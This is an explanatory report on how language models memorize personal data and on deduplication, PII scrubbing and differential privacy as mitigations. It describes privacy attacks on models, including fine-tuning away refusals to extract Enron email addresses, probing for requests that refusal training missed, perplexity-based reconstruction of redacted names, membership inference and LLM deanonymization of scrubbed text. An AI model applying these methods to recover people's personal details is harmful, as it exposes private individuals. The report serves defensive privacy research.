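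The 2026 Enron result mostly holds up. Removing the obvious address patterns excluded the easiest guesses, and the request for a list of addresses gave the model no names. But the decoys are a weaker control than they appear, because their addresses combined a fragment of the name with a two-digit number, which even a good guesser would almost never get right. Invented people with ordinary-looking addresses would have better tested whether the models had improved at guessing. The free lists could also include the addresses of well-known executives, which are easy to construct from a name. Still, guessing alone would be unlikely to reach 82% genuine addresses, so memorization is the better explanation for most of what DeepSeek-V3.1 produced.

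### Who can reach latent data

Ordinary users benefit most from refusals, because a latent number rarely appears in answer to a normal question. The 2023 researchers estimated that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT, apparently without anyone noticing how much training text it could emit. But the Enron questions of 2026 were also ordinary. If a developer's routine training makes a latent address easier to recall, a user can receive it without doing anything unusual.

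A persistent user can search for requests that the refusal training did not cover. Developers can block each one as they learn of it, and output filters and account limits slow the search, but the data stays in the model. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of commercial products in August and September 2025 that still extracted copyrighted text. GPT-4.1 required many more attempts than others and eventually refused to continue, with a recall score of only 4%.

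Customers who can fine-tune a hosted model have a more direct route to memorized data. Chen and colleagues recommend that providers inspect the examples customers upload. This check would catch a file full of names and addresses but would let through 1,052 trivia questions, so a provider would also have to test the fine-tuned model.

Refusals give the least protection once people can download the weights. All the models in the 2026 Enron experiment can be downloaded, so anyone with the hardware could repeat the training without a provider's checks. If the developer discovers a leak and releases a corrected version, the old copies stay in circulation.

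The developer may also have published a version without the chat training, and someone looking for memorized text would download that one instead. In the 2025 tests by Nasr and colleagues, the chat version of Llama 2 70B produced no matching text, and fine-tuning raised the rate to at most 1.44%. The original version, which Meta had also released, had a rate of 4.11% without fine-tuning.

However, people with the weights can't recover data that the model doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues also tried their method on a smaller Llama 2 model. After fine-tuning, it gave an email address for 98.2% of their questions about Enron employees, and every address was wrong. GPT-3.5 had got 69.9% right. Meta had tried to leave out websites known to hold a lot of personal information, and Chen and colleagues think this probably excluded the Enron emails. The complete lack of correct answers is a little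 suspicious, since a model that had learned the company's address format should have guessed a few correctly. If their explanation is right, though, Meta protected the addresses by leaving the emails out of the training text, since fine-tuning had already removed Llama 2's refusals.

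## Removing repeated text from the training data

Refusals leave memorized data in the model's weights. To reduce what the model memorizes, a developer has to change the training. The easiest change is deduplication, which removes repeated passages from the training text. Such passages are common on the web because news sites republish the same agency stories, shops use one template for thousands of products, and directories copy each other's listings.

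In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 100-character passage occurred in the training data of models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and how often it appeared in text the models generated freely. On average, the models generated a passage that occurred 10 times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once.

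Models generate a passage that appears ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appears once. If output were proportional to frequency, the ratio would be only 10. Cutting ten copies to one should therefore reduce the output of that passage by about 99.9%, rather than 90%. Kandpal and colleagues leave the cause open. Part of the reason may be that small increases in each token's probability multiply. A hundred characters are roughly 25 tokens, and making each token a third more probable makes the whole passage over 1,000 times as probable.

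The curve probably overstates the effect of exact copies, because text with many exact copies often has near-copies too. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) sampled 100-token passages that occurred at least 32 times in the Pile. Almost 30% of them also had a near-copy that differed in at most four tokens. Some of the thousandfold increase may therefore come from near-copies that Kandpal and colleagues did not count.

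### Finding repeated passages with a suffix array

Comparing every passage in a large dataset with every other would take far too long. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used a suffix array, which sorts the text so that repeats end up next to each other. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. The word "banana" has six, which in alphabetical order are:

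| Suffix | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The suffix array of "banana" lists the starting positions of its suffixes in alphabetical order: 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. If a string occurs twice, two suffixes begin with it, and sorting puts them next to each other. Here the suffixes "ana" and "anana" are neighbours that share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs at positions 4 and 2.

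Lee and colleagues joined all the documents in a dataset into one long sequence, built its suffix array and compared each suffix with the next one in the array. If two neighbouring suffixes began with the same 50 or more tokens, the program deleted the repeated passage from one of the documents. They had checked 25-token matches by hand and found no accidental ones, but doubled the length to be cautious. Building the array for C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web pages, took less than 12 hours on one 96-core machine.

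### Finding similar documents with MinHash

Exact matching misses pages that differ by a word every line or two. MinHash finds documents that are similar as a whole. It splits each document into overlapping sequences of words and estimates the Jaccard index, which is the number of sequences two documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

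Together, the texts "Call Ana Ruiz on 555 0142" and "Text Ana Ruiz on 555 0142" contain six different pairs of neighbouring words. Four of those pairs occur in both texts, so the texts' Jaccard index is 4/6, or about 0.67.

To avoid comparing full documents, MinHash gives each one a short list of numbers called a signature. The program applies a hash function to every word pair and keeps the lowest number in each text. It then does the same with other hash functions. With three functions and made-up numbers, the result might be:

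| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call Ana | A | 62 | 35 | 11 |
| Text Ana | B | 48 | 71 | 56 |
| Ana Ruiz | both | 17 | 88 | 43 |
| Ruiz on | both | 90 | 24 | 79 |
| on 555 | both | 53 | 66 | 28 |
| 555 0142 | both | 74 | 49 | 95 |
| **Lowest in A** | | 17 | 24 | 11 |
| **Lowest in B** | | 17 | 24 | 28 |

The signatures agree in two of three places, so the estimate is 0.67. This works because each of the six pairs is equally likely to get the lowest number, and the signatures agree whenever the pair with the lowest number is in both texts. The estimate equals the true value here by luck, since three hash functions give only a rough estimate.

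Lee and colleagues used five-word sequences and 9,000 hash functions, which they divided into 450 groups of 20. Two documents became candidates if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group. For documents with a Jaccard index of *s*, the probability of this is

$$1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

The chance that a pair of texts becomes a candidate is about 99.5% at a similarity of 0.8, 13% at 0.67 and 0.04% at 0.5. The program then compared the candidates directly and treated them as duplicates only if their similarity was above 0.8 on both the Jaccard index and a measure based on the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. The two messages about Ana Ruiz would not count as duplicates, so both copies of her number would stay in the training data.

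### What deduplication achieved in 2021 and 2022

Lee and colleagues ran both methods on four English datasets:

| Dataset | Near-duplicate documents | Tokens in repeated passages of 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B (single sentences from news) | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The creators of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates, but one 61-word sentence about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times in C4.

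The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and on versions deduplicated with MinHash or the suffix array, and had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. After two passes through the training data, 1.571% of the tokens generated by the original C4 model were part of a 50-token passage copied from that data. The share was 0.264% with MinHash and 0.168% with the suffix array, a six- to ninefold reduction. After one pass, the reduction was ten- to fourteenfold.

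Kandpal and colleagues counted how many different 400-character training passages two of the same models produced in a million samples. The original model produced 1,427,212 and the suffix-array model 68,090, about 21 times fewer. This is stronger evidence than the curve because it compares models trained with and without the repeated text.

Lee and colleagues found that deduplication did not harm model quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was no worse after deduplication and in some cases up to 10% better. The deduplicated models did worse only on test passages that also occurred in the original training data, which the model trained on that data had already seen. Deduplication also made the datasets up to 19% smaller, which reduces the cost of training. The researchers did not look for drawbacks, but they acknowledge that some tasks, such as answering factual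 questions from memory, depend on memorization, and that deleting repeated text could separate a passage from the text crediting its author.

Both papers studied older models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and neither tested whether the same reduction holds in models hundreds of times larger.

### Current open training pipelines

Developers who publish their methods now routinely deduplicate their data, often with later versions of the same two algorithms. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers first deleted identical documents, then used MinHash, which removed 24% of the documents it processed and left 9.8 billion. Finally, they split the collection into 56 parts and used suffix arrays to search each part separately for repeated passages, so a passage that occurred once in every part would not count as a repeat.

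The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also combines exact matching with MinHash, followed by a check based on edit distance. Its developers accept some wrong deletions in return for speed and for catching more duplicates. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes running MinHash on tens of billions of documents and using an extended version of Lee and colleagues' suffix-array software. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) instead follows exact matching with semantic deduplication, which uses another model to find and remove documents with very similar meanings. The paper gives memorization as one reason for deduplicating.

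Some pipelines leave repetition in the data or add it back. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) notes that many duplicates remain in FineWeb, a public web dataset, because its creators deduplicated each snapshot of the web separately. A page that stayed online for years could appear in dozens of snapshots. *K2-V2* (2025) deduplicated across 99 snapshots, but then repeated selected documents to control the mix of training text. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often a model generated training passages, so this repetition probably removes some of the protection that deduplication gives people named in those documents.

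### Near-copies that remain

In *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye tested whether near-copies of a text, or fuzzy duplicates, add to its memorization. They inserted invented 100-token passages into the training data of four small models, along with altered versions of each passage. They used membership inference to measure how strongly the models had memorized the original, and worked out how many exact copies would have the same effect.

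In the models for which the researchers give figures, a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 60% to 65% of an exact copy's effect on memorization. With half the tokens replaced, it still had 13% to 19%. Paraphrases had only 13% to 34%, and that effect apparently came from wording they shared with the original. Semantic deduplication may therefore protect privacy less than expected, since it targets shared meaning, while memorization depends mostly on shared words.

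Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a dataset whose creators had removed almost half the original text as near-duplicate documents. They chose 100 passages that each still had about 1,000 exact copies. On average, these passages had over 20,000 near-copies within 50 edits. Deleting exact repeats of 50 tokens would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits, each with at least 30% of the effect of an exact copy. If those effects simply add up, the near-copies would have the same effect as at least 750 exact copies.

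These passages are extreme cases, and the researchers extrapolated the counts from 5% of the dataset. Many near-copies are harmless template text, such as Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few details. A near-copy helps a model memorize a phone number only if it contains that number. Two directory pages that share a layout but list different people help the model memorize the layout, but not either person's details.

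A model can complete a passage even after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers removed every exact occurrence of 1,000 passages that a one-billion-parameter model had memorized, then trained the model again. It could still complete a significant share of them. Predictable wording and near-copies probably both helped, since the model had to produce only 25 tokens and many of the memorized documents were software licences.

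Near-copies make it harder to check whether a particular record was in the training data. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026), a test wrongly identified 92% to 99% of news articles that were not in the training data as part of it when similar articles remained after deduplication.

### One phone number on a thousand pages

Most personal details are too short for a deduplicator to find. A plumber's mobile number might appear in a directory, a club newsletter, a classified advertisement and a planning notice that have nothing else in common. Even a thousand such pages would contain no repeated passage of 50 tokens, and MinHash would not match any two of them. A much lower threshold would delete ordinary language. Lee and colleagues found that repeats shorter than 10 tokens account for about 90% of the text.

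Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, counted how often the personal details themselves occurred. They searched the output of models trained on the Pile for email addresses and ten-digit phone numbers from the Enron emails. Extraction increased with model size and with repetition in the training data, so they advise developers to minimize repeated personal information.

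Deduplication can also treat people on similar pages unequally. If MinHash groups a hundred directory pages that differ only in the name and number, it keeps one person's details in the training data and removes the other 99. Suffix-array deduplication may delete the repeated template but leave the names and numbers between its parts. Olmo 3's developers changed their deletion rule to avoid leaving such short fragments. To remove a number from every page, a developer has to search for the number itself, as scrubbing does.

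### Text that appears only once

The models Kandpal and colleagues studied very rarely generated passages that appeared once in the training data, and membership inference on those passages was close to chance. But the weights could still encode them.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed complex passages that two models had seen only once, early in training. They gave the models 32 tokens of each passage and compared the next 64 tokens the models produced with the original. Most passages were not memorized, but some were and stayed memorized through later training. Others seemed forgotten but reappeared later in training, without the model seeing them again. Small random changes to the weights could also bring them back.

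Some of these passages may have had near-copies that the researchers missed, because they counted only matches of at least 30 tokens as repeats. The paper's examples include a website disclaimer and an automated message from an Ubuntu chat channel. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by using random sequences of zeros and ones. Larger models needed fewer exposures to memorize a sequence, and large ones could memorize one after a single exposure. Random digits are an artificial test, but a phone number is also close to random. Today's leading models are also far larger than those of 2022.

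Deduplication lowers the average risk with little or no loss in model quality, so developers have good reason to do it. It is useful even with differential privacy, because many copies of one text can together have a large influence on the model. But it sets no limit on the risk to any one person. The model trained on deduplicated C4 still produced 68,090 different training passages in a million samples, and its developers could not have promised anyone that their text would be absent from them.

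## Scrubbing personal details from the training text

Scrubbing can remove personal details that deduplication misses. Before training, a program searches the text for names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and deletes or replaces them.

### How a scrubber works

The first stage uses pattern rules. An email address has an @ sign followed by a domain, and a phone number has a certain number of digits, so a short rule can find most of them. Names and places have no fixed format, so the second stage uses a named-entity tagger, a neural network trained on text in which people marked the names. It uses the surrounding words to decide whether "May" is a month or a person. Many developers run both stages with Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft.

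With an invented passage, the process looks like this:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Ana Ruiz, the only vet in Villarreda, began chemotherapy in May. Call 555 0142 or write to ana.ruiz@example.com. |
| After the pattern rules | Ana Ruiz, the only vet in Villarreda, began chemotherapy in May. Call PHONE or write to EMAIL. |
| After the tagger | NAME, the only vet in PLACE, began chemotherapy in DATE. Call PHONE or write to EMAIL. |

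If the tagger misses the village, the first sentence becomes "NAME, the only vet in Villarreda, began chemotherapy in DATE", and anyone who looks up the local vet can identify the patient. The pattern rules can also miss the number if the page spells it out as "five five five, oh one four two".

The developer also has to decide what, if anything, should replace each detail. Deleting it leaves broken sentences such as "Call or write to". Placeholders keep the grammar, but the model may learn to write placeholders itself. A third option is to use invented values. The tool in *CuratorKIT* (2026) gives a person the same false name throughout one sample and a new one in the next, so that nobody can link the samples. By default it leaves dates alone, because contracts make little sense without them.

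Using the same false name for a person across the whole dataset would preserve more information. However, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* that someone who sees the same pseudonym in many sentences can combine the clues. An invented phone number may also belong to a real person.

### What current tools find and miss

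Recall is the share of real personal details that a tool finds. Precision is the share of its detections that really are personal details. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured both for Presidio on medical and legal conversations containing invented personal details. They counted a detail as found if Presidio masked it under any label:

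| Detail | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phone number | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Person | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Location | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Date | 0.13 | 1.00 |

About seven in eight of the items labeled as dates were something else, such as a postcode or a quantity of medication. More than a third of the locations stayed in the text. Even the phone number result is a problem at scale, because missing 1% of the roughly 300,000 numbers in the Pile would leave 3,000 in the text.

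Presidio does much worse on harder tests. In *REDACT* (2026), it found only 7% of the most sensitive details, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio found 2% of partial mentions and 7% of deliberately disguised ones. *PIIBench* (2026) reports an overall recall of 13% for Presidio, but counts a detection only if the type and exact boundaries are right. A tool that masked "Dr Ana Ruiz" where the answer key had "Ana Ruiz" would get no credit, even though it had hidden her name.

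Language models are often better at leaving harmless text alone. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested them on mathematics tutoring transcripts, where Presidio wrongly flagged numbers in the exercises as personal details. The best language models matched Presidio's recall with up to 90% fewer false alarms.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a language model that it had converted from writing text to labeling it. The model marks each token in a passage as part of a private name, address, account number or other category, or as none of these. OpenAI reports a recall of 98.04% and a precision of 94.04% on a public benchmark. But *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a recall of 62.7% and a precision of 61.9% on 100 samples that come with the model. Dates accounted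 for 44.5% of the false alarms, more than any other category, and non-English addresses were the largest group of misses. The test was small, and its samples were built from seven templates, but OpenAI's own demonstration contains a similar error. In a sample work email, the filter masks a product's launch date, which doesn't identify anyone.

Tests disagree partly because they label personal data differently. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used a language model to relabel a popular benchmark under stricter definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, 59% to 86% of the labelled items no longer counted. One was in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the benchmark treats as containing a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Two other language models agreed with the new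 labels in only about 70% of the disputed cases they checked, so the old labels were sometimes right. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without the definitions used to label the data.

### What developers disclose

Some developers of open models and datasets list what they remove. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model whose developers replaced bank account numbers, email addresses and phone numbers in all its pretraining data. The list in *The German Commons* (2025) also includes IP addresses, credit card numbers and web addresses. FineWeb-2, a web dataset in more than 1,000 languages, removes only email addresses and public IP addresses, according to *EngGPT2* (2026).

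None of these lists includes names. All three pipelines would remove Ana's email address and leave the statement that she began chemotherapy.

Email scrubbing seems to work well. In a sample of FineWeb-2's Slovak text, *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) found placeholders in 3.74% of documents and a surviving email address in 0.009%. If the 0.009% rate held across the dataset's 5 billion documents, about 450,000 would still contain an address.

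OpenAI describes how it filters personal details from training text but doesn't disclose its error rates. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) says that the company leaves out websites that collect personal data, deduplicates the rest and then masks personal details with its own tool. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published for the EU, mentions "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" but gives no figures. Its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* acknowledges that some of the data may still include personal information. These documents don't show how much personal information remains or what kind.

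### Attacks on models trained on raw and scrubbed text

Lukas and colleagues tested how scrubbing affects the finished model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on court cases, company emails and reviews of healthcare providers. They trained some models on the raw text, some on scrubbed text, some with differential privacy (DP), which limits the influence of each record, and some with both protections. The DP models had an ε of 8.

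They then tried three attacks. In extraction, the attacker knows nothing about the training text, lets the model write freely and collects the personal details it produces. In reconstruction, the attacker has a training sentence with the personal details blanked out and tries to restore one. The model suggests candidates *C*, and the attacker inserts each one between the text before the gap, *S*₀, and the text after it, *S*₁. The attacker picks the candidate that gives the whole sentence the lowest perplexity:

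$$\hat{C} = \arg\min_{C} \operatorname{PPL}(S_0\, C\, S_1)$$

GPT-2 predicts text from left to right, so it can't use the words after the gap when it suggests a name. Scoring the whole sentence lets the attacker use those words too. On the court cases, this method restored 18% of the names, compared with 6% for an earlier attack that used only the words before the gap.

In an inference attack, the attacker also has a list of candidates that includes the right one. With 100 candidates, a random guess would succeed 1% of the time.

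The results for the 774-million-parameter model on court cases were:

| Measure | Raw text | DP | Scrubbed | Scrubbed and DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of personal details extracted | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Share of extracted details that were in the training data | 30% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful reconstructions | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Successful inferences from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
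| Membership inference score (0.5 is chance) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

The researchers left out details that GPT-2 could already produce before fine-tuning, so famous names don't explain the results for raw text.

The zeros for scrubbing may understate leakage, because Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to scrub the training text and to find personal details in the output. If the taggers missed an unusual name during scrubbing, they would probably miss it again when the model produced it. The researchers cite a test in which a tagger found 77% of personal details, or 84% to 93% after training on human-labelled examples, and conclude that scrubbing can't fully prevent leakage. Scrubbing also did little against membership inference, because the model could still memorize the rest of each sentence.

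DP, by contrast, left some leakage because it limits only what a model can reveal about any one record, and several records can contain the same fact. If five colleagues each mention Ana's chemotherapy in an email, the model can learn it from the five emails together. In this experiment, details that occurred only once in the training data never leaked from the DP models, though some leaked from the models trained on raw text. The 3% extraction rate may also include lucky guesses, since 97% of the details the DP model produced were not in its training data.

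Scrubbing and DP therefore make up for some of each other's failures. A scrubber can remove a name that occurs in hundreds of records, while DP limits the effect of a rare name that the scrubber missed.

Models newer than GPT-2 also leak this way. Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical conversations with invented patients, then gave it each patient's record with the personal details removed. The patient's city was among the model's top 50 predictions in 22.63% of cases, up from 8.03% before fine-tuning. If a hospital published scrubbed records but trained its model on the originals, attackers could prompt the model with the published records to try to recover the missing details.

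### Removing some people's details can expose others

Scrubbing one person's details can also change the risk to everyone else. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) first showed this with image classifiers in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They ranked 50,000 training images by how easily membership inference could identify them, removed the 5,000 most exposed and trained new models on the rest.

At a setting that wrongly flagged one unseen image in 10,000, the attack originally identified 1.5% of the training images. Based on the original scores of the 45,000 remaining images, that rate should have fallen to 0.1%, but it fell only to 0.6% because some images that had been safe became exposed.

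The likely explanation is that an image's exposure depends on the rest of the dataset. The most exposed images were unusual ones, and once they were gone, the next most unusual stood out. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset wasn't the cause. The pattern also persisted after the researchers removed duplicates.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, using each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, removed from the training data every address it produced, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining text. The new model stopped producing the deleted addresses but produced others. It took four rounds of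 deletion before the model produced no more addresses in response to the same prompts.

Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance, Borkar and colleagues retrained five models without deleting anything, and these revealed fewer distinct addresses than the models trained after a deletion. The newly exposed addresses had been relatively likely outputs from the start, so they were probably already close to appearing.

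This doesn't mean that scrubbing makes leakage worse overall. In another experiment, the researchers extracted 57 addresses from a model trained on half of the collection and 283 from one trained on all of it. Adding the rest of the collection also made the addresses in its first tenth over seven times as likely to come out. Some of that increase may come from better guessing, since many Enron addresses follow a pattern.

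A scrubber that removes nearly all addresses should therefore reduce the total number leaked, and may even help the people whose addresses it misses. Removing only a few is riskier because the model can then leak other people's addresses instead. Both language model experiments involved only email addresses and fine-tuning, so the size of the effect in pretraining is unknown.

### Identifying people after their names are gone

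Even a perfect scrubber leaves information about people in the text. If it replaced every name and place in a long blog, the posts might still reveal that the writer is a vet who once worked in a zoo, has two daughters and restores old motorcycles. Few people would fit that description. Combinations of ordinary facts have long been enough to identify people in census and health records, but identifying them from free text used to take an investigator hours.

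Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people from text stripped of direct identifiers. They used 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, usernames and other direct identifiers. A second model with web search then tried to identify each user. It identified 226, or 67%, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

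The researchers acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profiles aren't trying to hide. The summaries also kept details that a strict scrubber would remove, such as employers and the names of people the user knew.

For a second test, Lermen and colleagues drew on interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. They tried their method on 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and judged that it correctly identified 9 and misidentified 2. They had to check these matches by hand and can't be certain of them. Scientists who describe published projects are also unusually easy to look up.

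Scrubbed training data poses the greatest danger when someone can get hold of the text. Anyone can download an open dataset and search it this way. With a closed dataset, an attacker would first have to extract enough memorized text about one person from the model, which is much harder. But the model may also connect the clues itself. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who warned that models can violate privacy in ways far beyond what such filters detect.

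### What scrubbing costs

A scrubbed model is worse at predicting text, partly because it is meant not to predict personal details. In the court case experiment, perplexity was 9 for the model trained on raw text and 16 for the scrubbed one. When Lukas and colleagues masked the personal details in the raw model's output, its perplexity rose to 14, so most of the scrubbed model's increase came from no longer predicting those details.

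A model trained on scrubbed text can also learn to write placeholders where a name or number belongs, which users would notice. Furukawa and Oprea tested tasks in which the model had to use details that the user or a document had just provided, such as writing to a doctor with the patient's date of birth and phone number. The scrubbed model's replies were free of placeholders in only 64.3% of medical tasks and 84.8% of legal ones, compared with 100% for the model trained on raw text. Replacing personal details with invented values instead of placeholders should avoid this, but Furukawa and Oprea did not test it.

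Scrubbing names also removes knowledge about public figures. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes masking named entities throughout a pretraining dataset to remove such knowledge, so that the model would rely on documents it was given instead of what it had memorized. Most developers, however, want a model that can name a country's president. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, its models may learn from personal information to recognize public figures. OpenAI's Privacy Filter is meant to mask private people and leave public ones, but many people are both private and public.

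A developer can report a scrubber's recall, but this is an average over a test set and doesn't guarantee that any particular person's details were removed. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the tagger missed 10% to 13% of the names and was more likely to miss rare ones. People with rare names are therefore more likely to remain in the training data, where they are also easier to identify. Recall also doesn't measure how likely the model is to memorize and output a detail that the scrubber missed. Limiting that risk requires changing the training itself.

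## Training with differential privacy, step by step

Unlike deduplication and scrubbing, differential privacy (DP) limits the risk of memorization for every record in the training data. It works by adding random noise, which is easiest to see with a count.

### A noisy count

Suppose a clinic publishes the number of its patients who are having chemotherapy. A neighbour can already name 40 of them and is unsure only about Ana Ruiz. If the clinic publishes 41, the neighbour learns that she is having chemotherapy too.

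The clinic could add random noise to the count before publishing it. A common choice is Laplace noise, which is centred on zero. Each step of 1 away from zero makes a value less likely by a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number the clinic chooses. At ε = 1.1, that factor is about three. The published figure is centred on 41 if Ana is a patient and on 40 if she isn't. Any figure the neighbour sees is at most about three times as likely in one case as in the other.

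The average error is 1/ε, or 0.9 patients at ε = 1.1. At ε = 0.1 it is 10 patients, which would make the count useless for a village but hardly matter for a country.

The noise has to scale with the largest change one person can make to the result. The privacy blog *Ted is writing things* uses the example of a company that counts complaints and expects at most five a day from any user. The company needs five times as much noise as for one complaint per user. If somebody sends ten, the company must count only five, or that person's influence would exceed what the noise was designed to hide. DP training also caps each contribution and then adds noise in proportion to the cap.

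### The definition

Let *M* be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as the clinic's count or the training of a language model. Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record. *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The two datasets can swap places, so the limit applies whether someone adds the record or removes it. For a language model, the result is the trained weights.

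The δ (delta) allows for rare results that exceed the e^ε limit. It has to be tiny because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition even at ε = 0. With a million records and a δ of one in a million, that procedure would expose one person on average. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues therefore prefer a δ below one divided by the number of records in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016).

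When δ is zero, ε limits how much an observer can learn about whether a record was in the data. As Ted is writing things explains, the observer's odds after seeing the result are at most e^ε times the odds before:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | An observer who was 50% sure can become | An observer who was 1% sure can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% sure | 1.1% sure |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88.1% sure | 6.9% sure |
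| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% sure | 99.6% sure |

These limits hold even for an observer who knows every other record. Most real attackers know far less and will learn less. But at ε = 10, the definition allows an attacker to become nearly certain whether a record was in the training data, so any protection in practice depends on the attacker's limitations.

The same inequality limits extraction. Suppose a model trained without a certain web page would output the correct last four digits of a phone number once in 10,000 attempts. With ε = 2, a model trained with the page would do so at most about 7.4 times in 10,000, plus δ. This bound assumes that the number occurs in only one record, so the protection depends on what the developer counts as a record (the privacy unit).

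### One update of DP-SGD

In DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), Abadi and colleagues added noise at every step of training. They rejected the simpler approach of training a model normally and adding noise to the finished weights, because there is generally no useful limit on how much one record can change the weights of a neural network. To be safe, a developer would have to add so much noise that it ruined the model.

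In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient from a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that points in the direction that would increase the model's error fastest, so the program moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. An unusual example can contribute a very large gradient and dominate the update.

DP-SGD changes the procedure as follows:

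1. The program picks a batch at random.
2. It calculates a separate gradient *gᵢ* for each example.
3. It clips any gradient longer than a chosen length *C*, shrinking it to length *C* without changing its direction.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ*C* to every entry of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. It divides the result by the expected batch size *B* and updates the weights.

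Steps 3 to 6 produce the noisy average gradient

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_i g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

The update below is for a model with two weights. It uses a clipping length of 5 and a noise multiplier of 0.6. Example 4 is a page with Ana's phone number.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
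| 1 | (3, 4) | 5 | (3, 4) |
| 2 | (−1, 2) | 2.2 | (−1, 2) |
| 3 | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (1, 2) |
| 4 | (60, −80) | 100 | (3, −4) |
| **Sum** | (63, −72) | | (6, 4) |

Without clipping, the average would be (15.75, −18), almost entirely because of Ana's page. The clipped gradients sum to (6, 4). The noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 5 = 3 in each entry. If the program draws −2.4 and 3.6, the noisy sum is (3.6, 7.6), and dividing by four gives (0.9, 1.9). With a learning rate (step size) of 0.1, the program lowers the first weight by 0.09 and the second by 0.19.

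If Ana's page had not been in the batch, the clipped sum would have been (3, 8). The two sums are 5 apart, the most that any single example can contribute. Noise of this size could plausibly turn either sum into (3.6, 7.6), so an observer who sees the noisy sum can't be sure whether the page was in the batch. The noise also distorts the update, which would otherwise have been based on (1.5, 1).

If *C* is too low, the clipped average may point in a very different direction from the true one, but raising it too far makes the program add more noise than necessary. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting *C* to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

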